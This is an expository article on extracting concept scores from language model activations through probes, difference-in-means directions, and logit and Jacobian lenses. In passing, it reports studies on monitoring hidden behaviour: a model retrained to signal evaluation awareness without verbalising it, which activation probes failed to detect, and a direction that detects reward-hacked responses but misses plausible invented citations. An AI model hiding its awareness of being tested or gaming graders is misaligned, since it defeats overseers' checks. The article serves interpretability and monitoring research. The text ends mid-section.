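# Extracting one-dimensional concept scores from language model activations

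## What a concept score is and how it is tested

A concept score is a single number for how far a text has some property, such as positive sentiment, truthfulness or uncertainty. Researchers compute it from a language model's activations, the numbers the model produces internally as it processes the text, rather than from anything it writes in reply. They use such scores to rate large collections of text, to monitor models in use and to study how models represent meaning. To calculate a score, they multiply each activation in a list by a corresponding weight and add up the products. This arithmetic is simple, but it is hard to choose the weights and to know what the resulting score measures.

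### From a film review to one number

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers, sentences patterned on "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it." Each sentence had either two approving words or two disapproving ones. The researchers computed a sentiment score from the model's activations at the adjective, without asking the model for a rating and before it had generated any text.

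A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one. In GPT-2 small, this vector has 768 numbers. The vectors pass through the layers in order. Each layer has an attention block, which carries over information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on one token at a time. Each block adds its output to the vector it received. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines the residual stream at a given layer as the sum of a token's starting vector and the outputs of all blocks up to that layer. An activation is the value of that sum at one layer for one token. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the final activation into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The model's next token depends on these logits.

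A review of 20 tokens therefore produces 240 activations, or 184,320 numbers, and the researcher has to decide which of them to use. The choice of layer can change whether a word scores as positive or negative. In "Don't doubt it", the word "doubt" scores as negative in the first couple of layers and as positive a few layers later, once its activation reflects the "don't". Tigges and colleagues tested 27 examples of negation and found that the sentiment score at the negated word switched between positive and negative from the first to the tenth layer in 78 to 100 percent of cases, depending on how they had chosen the weights. Sadeghi and Becker use the last token of a text, at a layer a little under halfway up the model. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, average the activations of all the tokens in the text, which is one form of pooling.

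With an activation in hand, the score is

score = w·h + b

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a number added at the end. The dot product w·h multiplies each entry of h by the matching entry of w and sums the results. For example, with two dimensions instead of 768, let w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = 0. The activation h = (2, 1) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0, and the activation h = (−1, 0.5) scores −0.2.

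The vector w is an arrow from the origin, called the concept direction. Because this arrow has length 1, w·h is the projection of h on w, the position where a perpendicular from h meets the line through the arrow. All activations on the same perpendicular get the same score, so (2, 1) and (6, −2) both score 2.0 despite being far apart. In GPT-2 small, the score keeps one coordinate, the position along w, and discards the other 767. In an early Alignment Forum post, Fabien, a researcher at SaferAI, proposed a strict condition for when a direction encodes a concept. Each activation must split into a part along the direction that depends only on the concept and a remainder that depends only on everything else. A score can be useful even if its direction fails this condition, because the score only has to vary with the concept on the texts being studied.

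The sign, zero point and unit of a score are conventions. Reversing w turns a positivity score into a negativity score, changing b shifts every score by the same amount, and making w longer stretches the scale. Researchers choose these conventions differently. Khan and colleagues divide by the length of the direction. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the average training activation from h before applying the weights, so scores are measured relative to the average training text. *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?* (Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues, 2026) converts the scores to z-scores, which have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

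Without such a step, raw scores from two models are not comparable. Sadeghi and Becker report that the average variance per dimension among texts that share a label is about 0.01 in Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Google's Gemma-3-12B. A raw difference of 5 is therefore about 50 standard deviations along a typical axis in LLaMA, but less than a tenth of one in Gemma.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) show in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the weights w and the displacements between activations behave differently under a change of coordinates. If we stretch one axis of the activation space to twice its length, the gap between two activations along that axis doubles, but the weight on that axis has to halve to keep the scores the same. If we shift the whole space, the gaps stay the same, but b has to change. Weights and displacements are therefore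 different kinds of object, even though a computer stores both as lists of 768 numbers. Researchers who use one list for both purposes are assuming a particular way of measuring lengths and angles.

### The assumption behind the formula

The formula gives a score for any property, but whether that score means anything depends on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that a model represents a property as a direction in activation space. A score needs the version in *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), in which the projection of a text's activation onto a single direction rises or falls steadily with the presence of the property.

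In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers using the phrase by December 2025, up from 5 by the end of 2022. They object that the literature has not consistently treated the hypothesis as a claim that could turn out false. The strong form, that every property a model uses is a direction, has already been refuted. For instance, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and a projection onto one line cannot keep every day next to both of its neighbours. The weak form, that some properties are directions, is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample is not one of those properties.

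Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to one model, one layer, one property and one set of texts. Their survey includes an example where the choice of property made a large difference. Nanda and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the activations of a model that plays the board game Othello. The classifiers reached 62 to 75 percent accuracy when distinguishing black discs from white, but 99 percent when distinguishing "my" discs from "your" discs on the same boards. Low accuracy can thus mean that the researcher's definition of a concept differs from the distinction represented in the model. For sentiment, truthfulness or uncertainty, the hypothesis is a working assumption that may hold in one model and fail in another.

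### Three ways of choosing the weights

To compute a weighted token score, the researcher chooses vocabulary tokens associated with the property, gives each a weight, and uses those weights to combine the values that a lens assigns to the tokens. A lens is a readout from activations to vocabulary, such as the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The difference-in-means method uses two sets of texts, one with the property and one without, and subtracts the average activation of one set from that of the other. A linear probe is trained on labelled examples by fitting the weights that best predict the labels.

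Words are the easiest of these inputs to obtain, but they do not suit every property. In *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Nguyen and Leng (2025) observe that no single token makes "The earth is flat" untrue. They also note that a pair such as "king" and "queen" differs in sex, in first letter and in rank in a pack of cards. A longer word list reduces this ambiguity but does not help with a property that no word expresses.

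The choice of method may hardly matter when the data are very clean. Tigges and colleagues used single adjectives in a fixed template and found that, in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the difference in means and the weights of a probe pointed in almost the same direction. Their cosine similarity was 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

### Tests of a score

The basic precaution is to test the probe on held-out texts, which the researcher sets aside before choosing w and scores only afterwards. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) fits 2,049 numbers (2,048 weights and an offset) to 64 example sentences. With so many free numbers, a probe can separate almost any two groups of sentences, even randomly chosen ones, so only its success on other sentences is evidence that it detects the concept rather than having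 memorized the examples. The direction might also be specific to those 64 sentences. Reblitz-Richardson therefore refits each probe on 200 random resamples and treats the direction as stable if the refitted versions have an average cosine similarity above 0.8 with the original.

Wang and colleagues add a control task. They give each word type a random label, train a second probe on those labels, and subtract its held-out result from the real probe's. The subtraction removes whatever a probe gains by memorising one label per word.

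The usual measure of detection is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random text with the property scores above a random text without it. Suppose three positive reviews score 2.0, 1.1 and 0.3, and two negative ones score 0.5 and −0.7. The positive review scores higher in five of the six possible positive-negative pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Only the order of the scores matters, so their zero point and unit do not affect the AUROC. Reversing the sign of every score would give 0.17.

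Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, but that is sometimes too low a baseline. Khan and colleagues trained classifiers on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, using activations from Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model. The full activations gave a held-out AUROC of 0.969, while projections onto a handful of random directions gave 0.675. Evidently, almost any direction in that model carries some information about sentiment, so an AUROC of 0.65 from a hand-picked set of directions would show very little.

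AUROC also ignores degree. A score that ranks every positive review above every negative one has a perfect AUROC of 1, even if it ranks some mildly positive reviews above glowing ones. To test degree, researchers correlate the scores with human ratings on a scale. Spearman's correlation compares the two rankings, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 meaning no relation. Lyngbaek and colleagues obtained values between 0.64 and 0.70 for sentiment in fiction, Facebook posts and a mixed corpus of letters, news and blogs. They used a sentence-embedding model, which turns a sentence into a vector but doesn't generate text, so these figures are only suggestive for models that generate text.

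Held-out texts usually come from the same collection as the training texts, so they don't test for distribution shift, which is a difference between the texts used to build a score and the texts it is applied to. That needs a separate test. Lyngbaek and colleagues built a direction from fiction, including nineteenth-century Danish hymns, and its scores correlated at 0.66 with human ratings of Facebook posts. The correlation was 0.68 for a direction built from the Facebook posts themselves. Khan and colleagues tested for shift by training classifiers on film reviews or tweets, freezing every weight and decision rule, and then running them on 20,000 Amazon product reviews.

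Unlike these tests, steering intervenes in the model's computation. The researcher adds a direction to the activations while the model runs and observes how the output changes. A common form replaces the activation h with h + a‖h‖w, where w is the direction scaled to length 1, ‖h‖ is the length of h, and a sets the strength. Tigges and colleagues had a model continue an enthusiastic film review while they added increasingly negative multiples of the sentiment direction. The continuations became more hostile to the film but stayed coherent.

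Any large push disturbs a model, so a steering result needs a comparison. Khan and colleagues pushed the activations of Qwen2.5-3B by 5 percent of their length and measured the change in the model's preference for answering "positive" over "negative", in units of log-probability. On film reviews, a difference-in-means sentiment direction moved this preference by 2.33, while the strongest of 50 random directions moved it by 0.47. This is good evidence that the output is sensitive to the sentiment direction, but weaker evidence that the model relies on that direction when its activations are left unchanged, and Khan and colleagues decline to conclude that it does. Lee and colleagues likewise treat "a linear readout can recover the property" and "the model uses the property" as separate claims that need separate tests.

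### Points in dispute

People who use these methods disagree most plainly about accuracy. A probe can use any difference between its labelled texts, which helps it detect the property but also lets it pick up accidents of the training set. Users also disagree about how those effects balance out on new texts and prompts, and therefore about whether a simple average or a word list might be safer. They also dispute how well scores measure the degree of a property. Lyngbaek and colleagues found that neutral sentences lie off the straight line between the negative and positive averages, so a direction built from the extremes is only approximate in between.

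Another question is whether a score is related to the model's own computation, and what would count as evidence that it is. Sadeghi and Becker compared detection and steering for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In all six combinations of concept and model, the direction that detected the concept best was not the one that steered best, and directions closer to the difference in means steered better. Choosing weights by AUROC can therefore give a different result from choosing them by steering, even for the same concept in the same model.

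Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, retrained Qwen3.5-27B to print a marker in its answer whenever it recognised a prompt as an evaluation, but not to mention this in its written reasoning. They then tried to predict the marker from the activations that came before it, using difference-in-means directions, trained probes and word-based scores from the Jacobian lens. None of these three kinds of score consistently beat chance. All were built on the model as it was before retraining, so they could have failed because evaluation awareness is hard to capture or because retraining changed the model.

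## Scoring a concept through chosen vocabulary words

A weighted token score starts from a word list. To score happiness, a researcher might put "happy" and "joyful" on one side and "sad" and "miserable" on the other. The model has a vector for each word, which is the row of the unembedding matrix it uses to compute that word's logit. Adding the happy words' rows and subtracting the sad words' rows gives a concept direction.

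The main advantage is that anyone can read the words that define the axis. A critic who thinks that "miserable" belongs on a different list can remove it and recompute every score. By contrast, a difference in means or a probe consists of hundreds or thousands of unnamed numbers, and finding out what they respond to takes further work. The method also needs no labelled texts, so the direction cannot pick up accidental patterns in them, such as positive reviews being shorter. Researchers can fix the list before looking at any of the texts, and reuse it on another model whose vocabulary contains the same words.

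The idea is older than today's language models. An earlier method, semantic projection, applied it to static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector whatever the context. Researchers drew a line through the vectors for "small" and "large" and found that the order of animal names along it roughly matched people's judgements of size. A weighted token score does the same with activations, which change with the surrounding text.

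### From a word list to a direction

Let h be the vector that enters the unembedding matrix, and let w_v be the matrix's row for token v. The logit of v is w_v·h. The researcher gives each token a weight α_v, which is positive for words on the concept's side, negative for words on the opposite side and zero for the rest of the vocabulary. The weighted sum of the logits is then

Σ α_v (w_v·h) = h·(Σ α_v w_v) = h·q

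In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) start from this direction, q = Σ α_v w_v, to explain what a lens reads. A weighted sum of logits is an ordinary concept score with q as its weights. The score is also a sum of one contribution per word, so a surprising score can be traced to the words behind it.

Most researchers choose weights that sum to zero, and the reason lies in how a model turns logits into probabilities. The softmax function gives token v the probability e^(logit of v)/Z, where Z adds up the same exponential over the whole vocabulary. The log-probability of v is therefore its logit minus log Z, and

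Σ α_v log p_v = Σ α_v (w_v·h) − (Σ α_v) log Z

When the weights sum to zero, the last term vanishes, and logits and log-probabilities give the same score. Emotion words are rarely likely to come next. After "the film and", for example, the happy and sad words may share a tiny fraction of the probability, and the size of that fraction depends mostly on grammar. Zero-sum weights compare the happy words with the sad ones, regardless of how likely the two groups are overall. If a list has no opposite pole, its score can rise wherever an adjective is likely to come next.

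Many models rescale each activation to a standard size just before applying the unembedding matrix. As *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) shows, this step divides every logit at a position by the same positive number, which differs from one activation to the next. The division can change which of two texts scores higher, though it preserves the sign of each score and the ranking of words at a single position. Two researchers with the same word list can therefore rank texts differently if only one of them rescales.

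### Logits, probabilities and counts

The same readout can give at least three scores, which people sometimes treat as interchangeable. Suppose the vocabulary contains only four words, with logits of 3 for "happy", 1.5 for "joyful", 1 for "sad" and 0 for "miserable".

With weights of plus one half for the happy words and minus one half for the sad ones, the weighted logit score is 1.5 + 0.75 − 0.5 − 0 = 1.75. A second option is to add up the probabilities on each side and take the log of the ratio of the two sums. Z cancels here too, so the score is log((e³ + e^1.5)/(e¹ + e⁰)) = log(24.57/3.72) = 1.89. A third option is to count the happy words among the top-ranked tokens and subtract the number of sad ones. The top two tokens are "happy" and "joyful", so the score is 2 − 0 = 2.

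These values are close, but a single unlikely synonym can pull them apart. If the logit of "joyful" drops from 1.5 to −5, the three scores no longer agree even on the sign:

| Logit of "joyful" | Weighted logits | Log ratio of summed probabilities | Count in the top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.89 | 2 |
| −5 | −1.50 | 1.69 | 0 |

The weighted logit score counts every listed word equally, even one that the model would never use in this context. The log ratio depends mainly on the most likely word on each side, so an unlikely word hardly affects it. The log ratio therefore better measures whether the model would say something happy or something sad, but it has no single direction in activation space. A small change to the activation in the first row of the table affects the log ratio as if "happy" had a weight of 0.82 and "joyful" a weight of 0.18, and these weights vary between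 activations. Comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" after a question about the text is the two-word case, where the log ratio equals the logit difference.

Counts are the crudest of the three. A top-ten count rises by one when a word moves from rank 11 to rank 10, but doesn't change when a word falls from rank 11 to rank 10,000. Counts need no rescaling, though, because they use the ranks of the logits rather than their sizes.

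### The logit lens

So far, h has been the activation after the last layer, just before the model produces its next token. Concepts such as sentiment are often easier to find in earlier layers. The simplest way to read them there is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020). It applies the final rescaling and the unembedding matrix directly to an activation from the middle of the model, skipping the remaining layers.

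On the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, the results often made sense. For example, when the input stopped at the "aut" of "an autoregressive language model", the readout favoured the ending of "autoreceptor" in earlier layers and the correct ending in later ones. In the first few layers, the top tokens were sometimes nonsense.

This method is not guaranteed to work. Each layer could rotate the activations, and the model's output would be the same if later layers undid the rotation, but the intermediate vectors would no longer match the rows of the unembedding matrix. *interpreting GPT* gives two reasons why GPT-2 mostly avoids this. Each layer adds its output to the vector it received, so leaving the coordinates alone is easy to learn. Training also penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. These reasons make matching coordinates more likely but don't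 guarantee them, and the match gets worse with distance from the last layer.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures how each layer's activations affect the output instead of assuming that all layers share coordinates. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* builds it in three steps.

The first step is to find how, on one prompt, a small change to one activation in some layer would change the final-layer activation at the same position or a later one. For small changes the relationship is linear, and the Jacobian, a matrix of partial derivatives, describes it. In GPT-2 small, this matrix would have 768 rows and 768 columns.

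The second step is to average these matrices over all starting positions, all positions that follow them, and about a thousand prompts of ordinary text. The Jacobian for one prompt reflects both how the model uses an activation in general and how that prompt's context affects this use. Averaging keeps mostly the general part and gives one matrix J for each layer.

The third step is to multiply an activation by J and pass the result through the usual rescaling and unembedding matrix. The top tokens are those the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, across typical contexts. Setting J to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

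A word list needs only one more line of algebra. The score q·(Jh) equals (Jᵀq)·h, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The researcher can therefore pull the direction q back into the earlier layer once, and then score every activation with a single dot product. Each token has its own pulled-back vector, Jᵀw_v, which is called its J-lens vector. (Where the final rescaling also multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant, those constants go between Jᵀ and w_v.)

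Suppose activations are two-dimensional and the final layer encodes happiness on the first axis, so q = (1, 0), while an earlier layer encodes it on the second axis and the layers in between swap the two. An earlier activation h = (0, 2) then strongly encodes happiness. The logit lens gives it a score of q·h = 0, while the J-lens accounts for the swap by using Jᵀq = (0, 1) and gives it a score of 2.

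The lens can pick up content that appears nowhere near the scored token. Researchers at Anthropic told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of "crookedly", the top J-lens token was "orange" across a range of layers. Readouts were mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the final layers they switched to the rest of the word being copied. A word-list score therefore works best in the layers between, and the researcher still has to choose which layer to use.

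*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives a statistical justification for reading meaning from averaged derivatives. If activations follow a normal distribution, the average slope of a function equals the slope of the straight line that fits it best. J is then the best linear predictor of the average final activation from the current position onwards. Real activations depart from the normal distribution, and the later layers are not linear. Yan and colleagues measured both errors in Qwen3-8B and found that they grow with distance from the output, which fits the poor readouts in early layers.

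They also found that a small share of position pairs dominates the average. Some of these pairs involve a few positions that affect, or depend on, many others. Others link a position to itself or its neighbours, so they mainly concern the next few tokens. A J-lens score for "happy" therefore partly reflects whether the model is about to write a happy word, which is narrower than whether the text is happy. The lens recovered intermediate concepts better when they used only the 10 to 20 percent of positions with the largest effects.

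### U-Space

The most developed word-list score so far measures uncertainty. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from a single response whether a reasoning model's answer is wrong, without using examples of right and wrong answers.

The words came from two published lists, one of 61 words that signal uncertainty in text and one of 348 words that people had rated as conveying above-average certainty. A separate language model sorted the words into four categories: ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. Words that the scored model splits into several tokens were excluded. For Gemma 4, this left each category with 12 to 15 uncertainty words, such as "ambiguous", "unexplained", "contradictory" and "dubious", and 74 to 95 certainty words, such as "doubtless" and "unquestionably".

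For each word, Braun and colleagues computed the J-lens vector and scaled it to length 1. Within each category, they averaged the uncertainty vectors and the certainty vectors separately, rescaled both averages to length 1, and subtracted the certainty average from the uncertainty average. The subtraction removes what the two lists share, such as being formal English words. Apart from the rescaling, this is the formula for q with equal weights within each pole. Because of the rescaling, the effective weights on the unembedding rows may not sum exactly to zero. Finally, they made the four directions perpendicular to one another.

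Projecting an activation on these directions gives four coordinates, c. Braun and colleagues compute a nonlinear score from them. They scale c to length 1, double it, apply the function softplus(x) = log(1 + eˣ) to each entry, and take the length of the result. Softplus shrinks negative numbers towards zero, so strong certainty in one category cannot cancel uncertainty in another. The score is 2.63 if all four coordinates are equal and positive, 2.44 if one is positive and the others are zero, and 0.63 if all four are equal and negative. Because c is scaled to length 1, weak and strong uncertainty get the same score when the four coordinates have the same proportions. That is strange for a measure of uncertainty, though it matters less when the aim is to separate right answers from wrong ones.

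They read this score once, at the marker that ends the model's reasoning, in a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. To get an overall uncertainty score, they multiplied it by the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities during the reasoning. Entropy is a standard measure of how spread out probabilities are.

The test used three open models and 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, covering general knowledge, graduate-level subjects and competition mathematics. Wrong answers tend to follow longer reasoning, and length alone gave an average AUROC of 0.686, against 0.711 for the overall score. Braun and colleagues therefore also compared answers only with others of similar length, which brought length itself down to 0.524. The results under that control were:

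| AUROC for wrong answers, similar lengths | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.5 | Magistral 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty words counted in the written reasoning | 0.521 | 0.544 | 0.586 |
| Average entropy | 0.661 | 0.689 | 0.626 |
| Word-list score from activations | 0.663 | 0.667 | 0.676 |
| Word-list score × entropy | 0.684 | 0.710 | 0.683 |

The comparison between the first and third rows is the most useful for judging the method. Counting the uncertainty words in the model's writing is nearly useless, but using the same words to define a direction in its activations is informative. The overall score still reached 0.686 on the 77 percent of Gemma 4's responses whose reasoning contained none of these words, so it does more than a text search for them would.

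The word-list score is about as good as entropy, which needs no lens or word list. It is clearly better on Magistral and worse on Qwen3.5. Combining the two works better than using either alone on all three models when length is controlled for. Without that control, the combined score on Magistral has an AUROC of 0.657, below both the word-list score alone (0.685) and length alone (0.678). An AUROC near 0.7 is also far from reliable for a single answer.

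Braun and colleagues then applied the recipe to emotion. They wrote 12 words for each emotion and 12 for its opposite, such as "angry" and "furious" against "calm" and "patient", and scored 5,427 Reddit comments that people had labelled for emotion. The AUROC was 0.746 for anger, 0.768 for sadness and 0.798 for fear. Counting the listed words in the comments instead gave AUROCs between 0.513 and 0.667. They also checked that the sadness direction detected more than general unpleasantness by looking only at comments with a negative label. The sadness direction scored 0.670 on these comments, while a direction for negative feeling in general scored 0.430, below chance. A few dozen words were enough to distinguish between related emotions, at least in Qwen3.5.

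### A lexicon of distress and flourishing

A valence score for Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, uses counts instead of directions. Its builders wanted to know whether a model's reports about its own state match its internal readouts. They combined 105 tasks with three kinds of opening sentence. One kind reassured the model that it had plenty of time and little was at stake, another was neutral, and the third threatened it with replacement if it failed. They also varied the user's apparent mood (good, neutral, bad or not indicated), which made 1,260 prompts.

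The valence score is the frequency of words from a flourishing lexicon minus the frequency of words from a distress lexicon. Both frequencies are calculated from the ten highest-ranked J-lens tokens for every token of the opening sentence, in layers 13 to 22. Lists of 5, 15 or 20 tokens worked about as well as ten.

A prompt counts as distressed if it scores −0.638 or below, flourishing if it scores 2.020 or above, and neutral in between. This rule recovered the intended category for 80.6 percent of the prompts, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Separate thresholds for the two frequencies, 1.844 for distress and 5.280 for flourishing, raised that to 86.7 percent. Almost none of the matched words appeared in the prompt. Threats against the model raised the distress score about 15 times as much as a user's bad mood did. This suggests that the score responds to more than a gloomy tone,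 although a threat of replacement is also stronger language than a remark about a bad day.

The comparison with self-reports used a smaller set of 120 prompts. After each one, the researchers asked the model how it felt about the message and allowed only "positive", "neutral" or "distressed" as an answer.

| Agreement with the prompt's intended category | Self-report | Valence score |
|---|---|---|
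| Gemma 3 4B | 43.6% | 73.6% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 30.0% | 63.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 50.0% | 76.4% |

These figures show that a word count over J-lens readouts can recover the emotional content of a sentence in three different models. They are weaker evidence that the self-reports are wrong, because the self-reports are judged against the category the researchers had in mind when they wrote the prompt, and nobody knows what state, if any, the prompt produced in the model. The score also covers the opening sentence, while the self-report comes after the whole task. By the last token of the prompt, the difference in valence scores had largely disappeared, so a model that answered "neutral" then would agree with its own readout at that point.

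When the researchers also shifted the lens readouts along a valence direction, the score moved with them. Since the score is a count over those same readouts, this is little evidence of whether the direction affects the model's behaviour.

### Who picks the words

An axis defined by readable words is easy to inspect, but its direction depends on which words someone chooses. The words in the valence lexicon were chosen after looking at J-lens readouts on random prompts, and more of them relate to distress than to flourishing. This imbalance may partly explain why distress was easier to detect. Using a published list leaves less room for choice, but its words may still fit the concept poorly. The certainty list in U-Space includes "transpired", "eradicated" and "dignified", which sound confident but have little to do with being sure of an answer.

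One way to check a list of chosen words is to work backwards from activations to words. Braun and colleagues wrote 12 pairs of prompts for each kind of uncertainty, without using words for uncertainty. In one pair, a shipping charge includes a handling fee that "was never recorded" in one prompt and is 85 pounds in the other. The researchers took the difference between the two sets' average activations and read it through the J-lens. The words that ranked second out of 248,320 tokens were ones a person might have listed, "ambiguous" for ambiguity and "controversial" for conflicting evidence.

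For incompleteness, however, the readout consisted mostly of words for inability, such as "cannot" and "unable to", many of them in Chinese, while the list for that category contains words like "mysterious" and "unexplained". A missing number evidently brings up different words from the ones an English speaker would guess, so the list may be measuring a related concept instead. The directions for ambiguity, incompleteness and conflict also overlapped, with cosine similarities between 0.51 and 0.65, so the categories may not be very separate inside the model.

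When no suitable word list exists, the model's readouts can supply one. For reward hacking, where a response games the way it will be graded, Braun and colleagues took the difference between the averages for 70 pairs of hacked and honest responses and used its 15 top tokens as the positive pole. The negative pole was the average vector of 1,000 common English words. On 30 further pairs, the resulting direction had an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.93 in the three models. Unlike scoring with a ready-made list, this method needs labelled texts, but users can still read the chosen words for signs of what the direction detects, which they could not do with a probe of the same AUROC. The words here included "joke", "bizarre" and "supposedly", which suggests that the direction detects absurdity and pretence. Consistent with this, it did worst on cheats that look like ordinary text, such as plausible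 invented citations.

### Common words and a failed replication

GPT-2's last layer adds a fixed amount to each token's logit whatever the text, which tends to favour frequent words. In GPT-2 small, these amounts have a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of token frequency. In a weighted sum of logits, they add up to the same constant for every text, which shifts the zero point but leaves the AUROC unchanged. They can distort a top-ten count, since a rare word like "despondent" may never reach the top ten however sad the text is. The log ratio of summed probabilities is also biased towards common words.

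The correlation comes from an independent attempt to reproduce the J-lens on GPT-2, which raised a more serious objection. The test measured how highly each lens ranked the token the model would produce next, on 60 new prompts. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens in all 11 tested layers of GPT-2 small and in 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium. In the early layers of GPT-2 small, the J-lens's median rank for that token was in the thousands, while the logit lens's was between 1 and 43.

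The J-lens also lost on tokens up to five positions further ahead. This matters because it averages over all later positions, so next-token prediction alone could be an unfair test. Too little data probably doesn't explain the result either, since increasing the number of sequences from 30 to 150 made almost no difference. The implementation also passed a basic check, reproducing the logit lens exactly when J was the identity matrix.

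Leaving the first 32 tokens of each sequence out of the average improved the typical rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408, which fits the finding by Yan and colleagues that a few positions dominate the average. The J-lens still did far worse than the logit lens. The most plausible explanation is that GPT-2 suits the logit lens unusually well, because its layers share coordinates closely enough that a correction adds more noise than it removes. The J-lens's successes come from models with at least 4 billion parameters, and GPT-2 medium has 355 million. Nobody has shown at what size between those two the J-lens becomes the better choice, or whether size is the cause. A researcher with a new model would do well to compute the score through both lenses before relying on either.

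The replication also tried keeping only the largest 1 percent of the entries in J, and the J-lens then appeared to win in 7 of 11 layers. Across all 60 prompts, however, its top token was always one of the same nine filler tokens, such as commas and spaces. This kind of test can mislead because a readout that always gives common tokens will often rank the right answer fairly high while containing no information about the text.

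### Concepts longer than one token

The unembedding matrix has one row per token, so a concept that needs two tokens has no row of its own. Suppose Llama-3.1-8B has to complete a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. It should work out "black hole" before answering "event horizon". At layer 24, the J-lens ranks "black" eighth, but that ranking would fit "black coffee" equally well. Averaging the vectors for "black" and "hole" doesn't solve this, because "hole black" would have the same average.

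Gong and colleagues tested how well such averages approximate the vector of a whole word. They split each of 500 single-token words, such as "airport", into two pieces and checked whether a vector built from the pieces was closer to the original word's J-lens vector than to those of the other 499 words. The average of the two pieces' vectors passed this test for 23 to 67 percent of the words, depending on the model.

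Gong and colleagues' own method, Concept Lens, passed it for at least 98 percent in every model. It places the phrase in a fixed prompt that tells the model to remember a concept and then states that the capital of France is Paris. The activations on the Paris sentence still carry traces of the phrase. They subtract the usual activations at those positions, average what is left, and use the J-lens to convert the result into a vector for the layer they want to read. They score an activation by how closely its direction matches that vector's.

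Concept Lens can also search for phrases. It takes highly ranked single tokens such as "black", has the model complete them with the text as context, and scores the completions. In a test on 2,400 sentences that hint at a phrase without stating it, the intended phrase ranked in the top ten in at least one middle layer 36.6 percent of the time, averaged over five models. The rate was 54.5 percent with the R-lens, a variant of the J-lens designed to read early layers better, and 21.7 percent with Template Lens, an earlier method that chooses from a fixed list of phrases.

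Most of the failures came from the search. When Gong and colleagues added the intended phrase to the candidates, it reached the top ten in 80 to 99 percent of cases. This second figure matters more for a concept score, because the researcher already knows which phrase to look for. The drawback is that the direction no longer comes from the unembedding matrix alone. It depends on activations from a prompt that someone had to write, with a background average subtracted, which makes it similar to a difference in means.

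### Content that the model does not put into words

Some properties may never appear in a vocabulary readout, even when the model uses them. In one experiment from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. Claude used this property to correctly answer "unacceptable" when asked for the next word, but "adjective" was not among the top J-lens tokens anywhere in the passage. When Claude was instead asked for the next word's part of speech, "adjective" appeared among the top tokens at three positions in the same passage.

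A weighted token score could therefore be low because a property is absent or because nothing in the prompt leads the model to name it. Donnelly and colleagues' word-based scores for evaluation awareness did not consistently beat chance, and may have had this problem. Placing a question before the text can help, as it did here, but the score then depends on the question's wording as well as the word list.

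A vocabulary readout also doesn't show how its words are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" can all rank highly, for example, but the ranking doesn't show how they fit together. Similarly, a high score for sadness doesn't show whether the narrator is sad, a character is sad, or the model is about to offer condolences.

Editing experiments offer some support for this method. The Anthropic team split the vectors for various concepts into a part made of a few J-lens vectors and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the variance. Yet when the team used it to replace one concept with another, the new concept entered the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the remainder. The J-lens part therefore accounts for most of the effect on the model's output about a text. A word list may be the wrong tool for properties that the model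 processes without naming, which need example texts instead.

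## Subtracting the average activations of two sets of texts

The difference-in-means method subtracts the average activation of one set of texts from that of another, so it needs example texts instead of a word list. Researchers can use it for any property, including the truth of a statement, as long as someone can tell which texts have it.

An advantage of this method is that the researcher only computes two averages, so there are no training settings to tune and there is less room to memorise the examples. Quirks of individual texts partly cancel in an average, so a few dozen examples can be enough. By construction, the two groups also differ along the resulting direction. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) cites a theorem that if two groups have the same average activation, no linear classifier trained with a standard loss function can do better than giving every text the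 same answer. Deleting the difference-in-means direction from every activation makes the two averages equal, so it removes everything such a classifier could have used.

### The recipe

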